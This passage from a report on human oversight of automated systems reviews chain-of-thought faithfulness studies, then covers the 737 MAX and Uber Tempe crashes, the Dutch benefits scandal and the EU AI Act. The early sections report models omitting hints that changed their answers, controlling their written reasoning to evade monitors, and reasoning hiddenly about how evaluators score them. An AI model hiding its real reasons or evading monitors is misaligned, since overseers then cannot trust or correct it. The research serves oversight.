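3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

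One test is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question, then switches to B when a hint points to B. If its reasoning discusses only chemistry, it has left out something that changed the answer. In 2025, Anthropic ran this test on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

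*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One kind only reordered the options. The other five added text, and they made models switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation.

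The 69.7% rate covers only cases in which the hint had an effect, so it does not mean that 30% of the models' reasoning leaves out a real reason. Of the 29,880 runs with text hints, about one in ten ended in a switch that the reasoning did not account for. Some of those switches were probably coincidences, because a model that changes its answer at random has a one in three chance of landing on the hinted option. The test then marks its reasoning as unfaithful, although the reasoning may have left nothing out. The test can also miss omissions, because it detects only the influence that the researchers planted, and a real claim file may contain several others that nobody thought to look for.

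### How the score depends on the judge

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: blunter hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The definition alone can make a large difference, as Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, showed by scoring the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of three AI models to judge the cases that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, gave the 69.7%. The gap between the last two varied greatly with the hint:

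| What the hint told the model | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 was used to judge whether the answer depended on it. Reasoning that mentions the professor's view, works through the chemistry and reaches the same option passes the first test but may fail the second. In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, the search and panel found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened in two cases. The choice of judge also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one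 method and seventh under the other.

Young does not say which method is right, and nobody labelled the cases by hand to provide an independent standard. The better method probably depends on the use. A bare mention of the professor is enough for a reviewer who wants to know what to check, but someone who wants to predict the next answer has to know whether the professor's opinion made the difference. A provider could truthfully advertise DeepSeek-R1 as either 94.8% or 74.8% faithful, so a buyer learns little from such a figure without knowing the method behind it.

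### Private reasoning and the final answer

A supervisor may never see the chain of thought, because many products show only the final answer, perhaps with a short justification. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the chain of thought and the final answer for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the 12 models had given the hinted answer.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
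|---|---|
| In both texts | 32.4% |
| Only in the private reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely here too. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, such words appeared in the private reasoning in 93% of cases and never in the final answer. For Qwen3.5-27B, they appeared in the private reasoning alone in only 19.6% of cases.

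The word search probably exaggerates the gap. Its list includes common words such as "source", "pattern" and "expert", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. Young suggests that the gap arises in training, because developers often reward models for correct final answers and not for complete ones. Part of the gap may arise simply because final answers are shorter. Still, an official who reads only the final justification for refusing a claim has much weaker grounds for ruling out a hidden influence than an investigator who can read the model's private reasoning, if the provider logged it.

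### Deleting a step to see whether it mattered

A chain of thought can mention everything relevant and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. In one medical case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote eleven steps, including one that cited an unusual white blood cell count, and diagnosed blocked blood vessels after a heart procedure. Across 486 medical questions, deleting any single step changed Opus's answer less than 2% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a deletion changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks.

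Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that matter individually. But a low score on the deletion test can also mean that there was more than enough evidence. A dermatologist who sees five signs of melanoma would not change the diagnosis if one were removed. Two of the paper's results suggest that this happens with models. Kimi-K2.5 relied on its written steps to solve mathematics problems, getting 96% right with them and 2% without, yet deleting any one step changed only about 1% of its answers. Deletions mattered more on film reviews that Basu and Chakraborty wrote to contain conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models whose reasoning was otherwise mostly decorative, deletions changed 28% to 35% of answers on these reviews, compared with 3% to 18% when the review contained a single cue.

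Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the steps that a model's predictions depend on with the steps that its text presents as support. Suppose step 5 follows logically from steps 2 and 3, but the model would have been much less likely to write it without step 1. The dependence on step 1 is then missing from the argument as written. If *D* is the total dependence on earlier steps, it splits into

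*D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂

where *D*₂ is dependence on the supporting steps and *D*₁ is dependence on anything else in the chain. The unfaithful share is *D*₁/*D*. In their tests on mathematics and questions that require combining several facts, reasoning was less faithful where the model was less certain of its answer. Unfaithfulness had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was correct. A supervisor who sees a system get case after case right therefore has little evidence that its written reasons are the real ones.

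### When incomplete reasoning is still informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objects that most monitoring does not need complete faithfulness. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten previous attempts, this time with a clue to the answer. A correct answer then almost certainly came from the clue, since a number like 4,056 is hard to guess. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others took work to decipher, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a phrase plus 4,002.

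The reasoning often failed to mention clues that were easy enough for the models to use without writing anything down. But in 21,272 runs with harder clues, which the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for deciphering it. This suggests that written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to complete the task.

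METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and judge whether there had been a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that relied on a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did about as well when the clue was trivial and the reasoning did not mention it. It could probably tell because a correct answer to a very hard problem appeared without a solution. The reasoning for a decision about a benefit claim may not have such an obvious omission.

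A detector with these rates would also raise mostly false alarms if hidden influences were rare. If one answer in 100 relied on a clue, it would raise about 475 alarms in 10,000 answers, and only 99 would be correct. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models follow the clues reliably, and it tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, suggest that written reasoning has since become less dependable. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to Forkast, Astra scored 60.9% for controlling the content of its written reasoning, up from 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with more control over that text can reveal less in it about the underlying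 computation. OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But OpenAI also warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning, and takes this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". The card has a section on that ability but none on the hint test. The same is true of the headings in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the card for the November model. These newer measures aren't comparable with Young's 39.7% to 89.9%, because they cover what a model can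 do with its reasoning when asked, while Young's figures concern what models left out unprompted.

### Reading the computation directly

Interpretability researchers try to study the network's internal values instead of the text it writes. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as the final answer, from those values. If a probe can predict the answer when the model is on the second of twenty steps, the remaining steps probably did little to determine it. Young cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who used probes and found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasons for it. According to Basu and Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced answers to two competing processes, one that works through the problem and one that retrieves a stored answer. Where retrieval dominated, the written reasoning could be an argument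 made up to fit the retrieved answer.

This kind of work can also find influences that nobody planted. Anthropic found evidence that Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026), had in some training cases reasoned internally about how an evaluator would score its work. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that none of this appeared in the written reasoning, so someone who read only the text would have missed it.

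A successful probe shows only that the network's internal values contain some information, which the network may not use. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the values and see whether the output changes. They also have to decide in advance what to look for, and they need the network's weights, which a deployer that rents a model over the internet does not have.

### What the supervisor may infer

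For the port turn, an operator with a readable planner may infer that the ship will turn the same way whenever the planner calculates the same costs, even in untested encounters. The operator still has to check that the fishing boat is there.

Input scores show an operator where to look first. If the radar echo has by far the highest score, it is sensible to check that input, but only rerunning the system without the echo can establish whether the ship would have held its course.

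Officials can learn more from what written reasoning contains than from what it leaves out. If the reasoning for refusing a claim relies on a payslip being missing, and the payslip is in the file, the official has good reason to stop the refusal, even if the text is incomplete. But if the text never mentions the claimant's nationality, the official cannot infer that nationality played no part. Nor can the claimant, even if the deployer offers the same text as the meaningful information that the law may require. The provider could test whether nationality affects decisions without any explanation, by changing the nationality in a large number of claims and comparing the results.

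A supervisor would see a probe's output as a warning light, for example one that comes on when the model seems to have computed its answer before processing the evidence. The supervisor could not check how the probe works, just as the doctor in Durán and Jongsma's argument cannot check the heat map. The supervisor would need to know how often the light comes on for sound decisions and how often it stays off for bad ones.

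## Evidence from accidents, public agencies and workplaces

An explanation cannot help a supervisor who does not know the system is making a decision. In October 2018, the pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX struggled for several minutes against an automatic function that neither their flight manual nor their training had mentioned, according to a statement by Indonesian investigators reported by PBS. Accident investigators can read flight recorders and approval files, so they can often establish what a professional saw in a real emergency and what the regulator knew beforehand. But they cannot rerun the flight with a better display, so whether an explanation would have changed the outcome is always partly a guess.

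### The Boeing 737 MAX

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how MCAS countered this:

1. It became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
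2. If a sensor reported that the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels.
4. If the reported angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS acted on the false reading and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push but did not fully reverse the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

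The captain's control column shook, which warns of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's side disagreed with those on the first officer's side. One bad sensor was causing all of this, but none of the alerts that the NTSB lists identified it. An accurate display of why MCAS was pushing the nose down might not have helped much either. It would have shown that the angle of attack was too high, because MCAS was acting on the sensor's false reading. The pilots needed to know that the two sensors disagreed, and which switches would disconnect the stabiliser's motor.

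The regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not know enough about MCAS either. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, concludes that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so could not independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. MCAS became much more aggressive during development, but some of the certification documents were not updated to reflect this. A description of MCAS was also removed from the draft of the pilots' operating manual, so the FAA board that evaluates pilot training was not fully aware of the function. This deletion reduced transparency for both the supervisors (the pilots) and the regulator, although people often discuss the two kinds of transparency as alternatives.

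In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted push and counter it immediately. In the supervised-accuracy formula, this amounts to setting the correct rejection rate *r* close to 1. Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the test only moved the stabiliser and did not simulate a failed sensor, so the pilots had no shaking column or conflicting airspeeds to distract them. FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to account for several alarms at once. A regulator that had asked for a test with all the alarms might have found the problem before the aircraft carried passengers.

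A different crew had stopped MCAS on the same aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault. The pilots noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Their manual had no entry on MCAS, but they recognised the symptom and knew a procedure that dealt with it.

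Investigators looked into that flight only because the next one crashed. Crews who deal with a fault and land safely seldom get this much attention, so accident reports can't show how often supervisors cope with little explanation, and they probably make supervisors look less capable than they are.

Pilots were supposed to have received more information before the second crash, that of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Boeing had informed all operators about MCAS four months before the crash, according to the NTSB. But Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the instructions came in writing and that regulators did not order formal training.

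This time the two sensors differed by 59 degrees. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. The data are consistent with the electric trim being on again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

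Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have saved the aircraft. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the Ethiopian investigators concluded that MCAS alone made it unrecoverable. The NTSB argued that the crew's response, their management of engine thrust and failures in the airline's training also contributed. No explanation would have saved the aircraft if the Ethiopian investigators are right. On the NTSB's account, the crew mainly needed practice, because they appear to have found the right switches but could not manage what came next.

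More explanation, most likely through the manual and training, might well have saved the Lion Air flight. It is much less clear that it would have saved the Ethiopian one. Better information for the regulator could have helped both, because a regulator can demand a different design. The FAA (2022) begins its list of safety issues with MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the trim. All three are faults in the aircraft that engineers can fix without relying on a pilot to notice anything.

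The NTSB also asked for design standards for cockpit diagnostic tools that would direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alarms go off at once. It compared the crashes to that of Air France flight 447 in 2009, whose crew received a succession of failure messages but could not quickly work out that blocked airspeed probes were the cause. The guidance the NTSB recommended is much shorter than an account of the decision logic and deliberately omits most of it.

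### The Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, and there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of the woman as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour:

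| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
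| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back from braking for one second because the company was worried about false alarms. The software gave the operator no warning during that second, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

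The operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but none of the changing classifications. But the operator was not looking at the tablet or the road. A phone near the bottom of the centre console was streaming a video, and the operator looked down towards it 23 times in the three minutes before impact. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

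Showing the classifications probably would not have helped. The operator was watching a video and would not have read them. The street was lit and nothing blocked the view, so an attentive operator could have seen a person with a bicycle, which the software never identified. The NTSB estimates that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. It also ruled out the operator's knowledge of the automated system as a factor.

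If the car had sounded an alarm when the classification began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, the operator would have had about 1.8 seconds to look up and brake hard enough to stop in time, which might have been enough. However, the software may also change its classification of many harmless objects, and operators soon ignore an alarm that is usually false.

Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted a better safeguard, a system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically. Uber turned it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the operator did nothing, automatic braking would have prevented the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the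 other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

Regulators could see very little of this before the crash. The federal road safety agency asked developers for voluntary safety reports but published no evaluation of them. By the time of the NTSB's investigation, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. Arizona imposed few restrictions, and the NTSB lists the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. A regulator could have found the fault without following the software's calculations, by asking what the car would do if someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

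Uber also failed to supervise the operator. It had installed cameras facing the driver's seat, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and that kind of repetition makes it hard to stay attentive. When testing resumed, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that sends an alert if the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

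Access to the decision logic proved most useful after the crash. The car had recorded its sensor data and decisions, and Uber gave a detailed playback to investigators, who could trace the error to the discarded tracking records. Uber then changed the software to keep these records. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber also told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Records also helped to check the operator's account, since the operator claimed to have been distracted by the tablet, but its log contained no interaction at that time.

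### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to give applications for childcare benefits a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores by hand. These officials had far more time than a pilot or a driver, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no information about why the model had rated an application as high-risk.

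One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020, but it investigated only after the wider affair had become public, when the model had been in use for years. The tax administration had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It often demanded that they repay all their benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a small mistake or a missing document. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

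If the officials had seen the reasons, they could have checked each one against the file, and objected when nationality had raised the score.

But it is far from certain that many would have done so. The data protection authority found that the administration also used applicants' nationality when it looked for organised fraud, so some officials might have accepted nationality as a good reason. Even an official who ignored the score could have found a mistake in the file, and the rules required harsh repayments even for small mistakes. Explanations for staff might have protected some families, but probably could not have prevented the scandal.

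The parents needed reasons more than the officials did. Many could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong, and some who asked for their files received largely blacked-out pages. They were in much the same position as the teachers in Vredenburgh's example. A supervisory body could have found the unequal treatment by looking at the list of inputs or, much as Krishnan suggests, by comparing the scores of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

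### Software engineers who cannot read every line

Software teams have begun to face a similar problem with AI tools that write code faster than people can review it. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five software practitioners about how they supervise such tools. One, a software architect, estimated that reviewing a piece of AI-written code takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why".

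The teams have responded by relying less on reading and more on other safeguards. They write more detailed specifications before the AI starts and add automatic checks that reject code if it breaks a rule. One team also uses AI agents to check whether other agents have drifted from the plan. Human reviewers concentrate on what these checks miss, such as whether a change fits the overall system design and whether the team will be able to maintain it in a few years.

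A senior engineer at a digital agency called what people need for this "operational explainability". It must be possible to diagnose and reconstruct the code on demand, using logs, diagrams and other overviews, even if nobody has read every line. This is an attractive alternative to full access and blind trust, but it is the view of one person, who later became a co-author of the paper. Stolze had finished the analysis scheme by then and checked the quotations independently. The researchers also surveyed 50 computer science alumni, of whom 15 wanted support with monitoring and traceability tools and 23 wanted support with standards for reviewing AI-written code. Because this was a convenience sample, the figures are only a rough guide to what engineers want.

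How much the engineers want to understand also depends on the stakes. The architect thought that nobody may need to understand the individual lines of a short-lived prototype, but that someone must understand every statement in a database migration. An organisation that followed this rule would set the level of access for each task rather than for the whole AI system.

Explanation "on demand" works only if somebody notices that there is something to ask about. An engineering manager in the study described a project in which AI-written changes piled up for months without enough review. By the time the design problems became visible, the team had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature. The manager thought they might have noticed earlier if people had written the code, because there would have been less of it.

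The approach also suits software better than ships. A software team can usually test a change before release and undo it afterwards, so it can look for the reasons later. The MAX pilots could not, and a system whose decisions engineers could reconstruct on demand would have come too late for them, though it would have helped passengers on later flights.

### What supervisors ask for

Faas and colleagues also used the workshops on checking an AI grader, described earlier, to ask what supervisors need from their work. Four groups of three people each took part in two sessions of two hours. They first checked the AI's grades and discussed the experience, then designed their ideal screen on paper.

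Faas and colleagues identified four needs among participants: insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, clarity about their own role and responsibilities, a chance to contribute something meaningful, and an exchange of ideas with other supervisors and with the AI. Some found it more satisfying to concentrate on borderline cases, where they could make sure the grading was fair. Others preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though the errors may be in other tests.

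The last three needs have little to do with decision logic, but the Tempe operator's job met them poorly. The operator worked alone, watching a car drive the same 11-mile loop and staying ready to act at any moment. Better explanations would not have made that job much less dull. A deployer could try to improve it by rotating tasks or, as Uber eventually did, by adding a colleague.

The twelve workshop participants designed screens on paper, and nobody used those screens to catch errors. The workshop therefore offers ideas about what to build but can't establish that they work. People are also unreliable judges of what helps them, as Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study showed.

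Experienced professionals are less interested in explanations than the designers of AI systems expect. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them in military or government work, for an average of 23 minutes each. The researchers expected everyone to want explanations, and the consent form mentioned the idea that AI systems are "black boxes". But only about half of the participants said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Several did not care how the system worked, or did not need to know.

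Many of them wanted to be able to ask an experienced user who knew how a system usually behaved or, particularly when it did something bizarre, an engineer they trusted. They also liked to "poke around" by changing the inputs to see what happened. One participant who had to brief commanders disliked presenting an answer without knowing where it came from. This person changed inputs one at a time, compared the results with an independent analysis, and did not use a tool they still could not understand.

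Hoffman and colleagues turned these wishes into a "Stakeholder Playbook", a list of what people in different roles want to know and whom they want to reach. Trainers, for example, want a large collection of cases at the edge of what the system can handle, so they can teach users to recognise when such a case is approaching. Policymakers want demonstrations of these cases and descriptions of the system's limits. Lawyers and buyers want to know its biases and assumptions. Many of these requests concern how a system fails, and a provider can answer them without explaining any live decision.

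The study did not test whether people who get this access supervise better. Its participants were mid-career or senior professionals with postgraduate degrees, who may find it easier than most to reach an engineer. Their preference is still plausible, because an engineer can answer follow-up questions and admit to not knowing, which a fixed explanation on a screen cannot do. But the engineer has to know the answer, and an operator with 20 seconds to stop a turn has no time to call, so the operator would have to talk to the engineer before the ship sails.

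## What laws and regulators require, and for whom

A supervisor who wants to see a system's reasons, or to question the engineer who built it, usually depends on what the provider and deployer choose to offer. Lawmakers have begun to make some of this compulsory. Their rules differ in who receives information (the supervisor, a regulator or the affected person) and in what they receive. This may be the reasons for a particular decision or something less, such as a list of conditions in which the system often fails.

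### What the EU AI Act gives supervisors

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its main duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits, credit or a job. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, whose AI components can count as high-risk if they affect safety.

Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, deployers must be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger people. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so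 a provider whose system has no such ability apparently has nothing to describe. A benefits office might therefore learn that a fraud model makes more mistakes with self-employed claimants, but not why it flagged a particular claimant.

Article 14 is about the supervisor. Its fourth paragraph, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in full, lists five things that the provider must enable supervisors to do. The examples in the last column do not come from the Act.

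| Point | The supervisor must be able to | Example: a system that flags benefit claims as possible fraud |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies | The official knows that irregular incomes confuse the system, and notices if the number of flags suddenly doubles |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Training warns the official that people tend to accept flags unchecked |
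| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The official knows whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or a score higher than 80% of claims |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | The official can pay a claim that the system flagged |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | The official can switch off the flags without stopping everyone's payments |

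All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, when technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

Article 14's most detailed rules on checking cover remote biometric identification, which includes picking a person out of a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. The people verifying the match have to check the evidence, but they do not have to know how the software found it.

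### Two readings of Article 14

None of the five points mentions reasons, an explanation or the decision logic. On a narrow reading, a provider can therefore comply without giving the supervisor any of these. It would still have to supply test results, a description of known weaknesses, a clearly labelled output, and a way to override or stop the system. Durán and Jongsma could accept this, since it amounts to a reliable system and a supervisor who remains free to disagree with it.

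The wording favours this reading in several places. Point (c) mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and only those that are "available". The Act's drafters could also have required an explanation explicitly, as they did for affected persons in Article 86.

Spain's AI supervision agency reads the article more broadly. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) states that providers must build a system "to allow its reasoning mechanisms and results to be interpreted". It argues that people can't monitor a system without understanding how it works, and can't understand it unless it is transparent. To meet point (c), it recommends counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result.

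The text of Article 14 also gives the broad reading some support. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and point (a) includes detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A Dutch tax official who saw only a high risk score could not have detected that the applicant's nationality had raised it.

But AESIA is too quick to infer that supervisors need access to a system's reasons because they need to understand it. A list of inputs would also have shown the official that the model used nationality. Nor does access guarantee effective oversight, since the students in the vehicle experiments saw faithful reasons but did not reject significantly more of the system's errors.

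The guide's examples are less demanding than its general statement. For a system that grants social aid, officials should learn whether it follows the aid policy, how accurate its predictions are, and whether it treats similar families alike. They should also get details of every prediction and decision, though the guide does not specify that these include reasons. The families, by contrast, should be told in plain language why they received a certain amount or nothing, and what would have had to be different for the system to accept their application.

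AESIA also suggests a "forced error mode", in which the system makes mistakes on purpose to find out whether its users are too trusting. A deployer could use it to estimate its staff's correct rejection rate. The guide is not binding, and AESIA wrote it to help companies until European standards are ready.

The narrow reading fits the article's wording better as a general rule. But the article requires oversight to be effective, and what that takes depends on the job. An operator with a good camera view may need only a stop button and a clear idea of when the software fails. If officials cannot tell false flags from true ones without seeing the reasons, a provider that offers no reasons will struggle to show that officials can oversee the system effectively. A provider could find out whether its own product needs to give reasons by testing officials with and without them.

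The Act does not expressly require such a test. Article 13 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, which is *a* in the formula for supervised accuracy. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires anyone to report *h* or *r*, or sets a minimum for them. A deployer could therefore read in the instructions that a system is right 95% of the time, appoint a supervisor as the law requires, and never find out that the supervisor makes the results worse.

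### Trained staff and a right for affected persons

Article 26 requires the deployer, rather than the provider, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Authority helps give supervisors causal power, and training gives them some of the knowledge they need. But unless a court or regulator decides that "support" includes enough time, a deployer could comply by assigning a well-trained official who has 200 flags to check in one morning.

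The same article requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. The notice need not explain the decision, but people have to know a system was involved before they can challenge its role.

Article 86 goes further by letting people subject to a decision that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers decisions that an official makes with the system's help. For example, a claimant might learn that software flagged the claim for a mismatch between payslip and tax record, and that an official then refused it because the claimant had not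 declared a second job.

It has large gaps, though. It does not cover critical infrastructure, such as the control of a power grid, or systems that are high-risk only because they are part of an Annex I product. EU and national law can make further exceptions. It also does not require the deployer to disclose the complete decision logic, since "main elements" covers much less.

Article 86 requires the deployer to give the claimant an explanation, but Article 13 requires the provider to describe the system's explanatory abilities only "where applicable". A benefits office that buys a system without checking what the system can explain may therefore owe claimants explanations that it cannot produce. Its safest course is to make the ability to explain decisions a condition of the purchase.

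### A later start and an unfinished standard

Providers originally had to comply with Articles 13 and 14 for Annex III uses from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed this. Both articles now take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. No court has therefore had the chance to choose between the two readings, and none is likely to for some time.

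A technical standard may settle the matter in practice before then. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then formally recognises them. Under the Act, a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. If the standard on human oversight required access to a system's reasons, most providers would probably supply it, however lawyers interpreted Article 14, but few would do so if the standard required only a description of the system's limits.

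That standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists 29 May 2026 as the project's start date and September for the draft. The standard will contain terminology, requirements and guidance on human oversight for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. In December 2025, AESIA still expected a single standard to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Oversight now has its own part, but it will be hard to make a standard for every sector specific about both supervisors who have 20 seconds and reviewers who have a month.

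### The phone contract that cost ten euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives affected people more than the AI Act gives supervisors. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result, until the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the question.

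A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found that she could not afford it. The company that made the assessment, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told CK when she asked how it worked that certain social and demographic data had been given "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the actual assessment.

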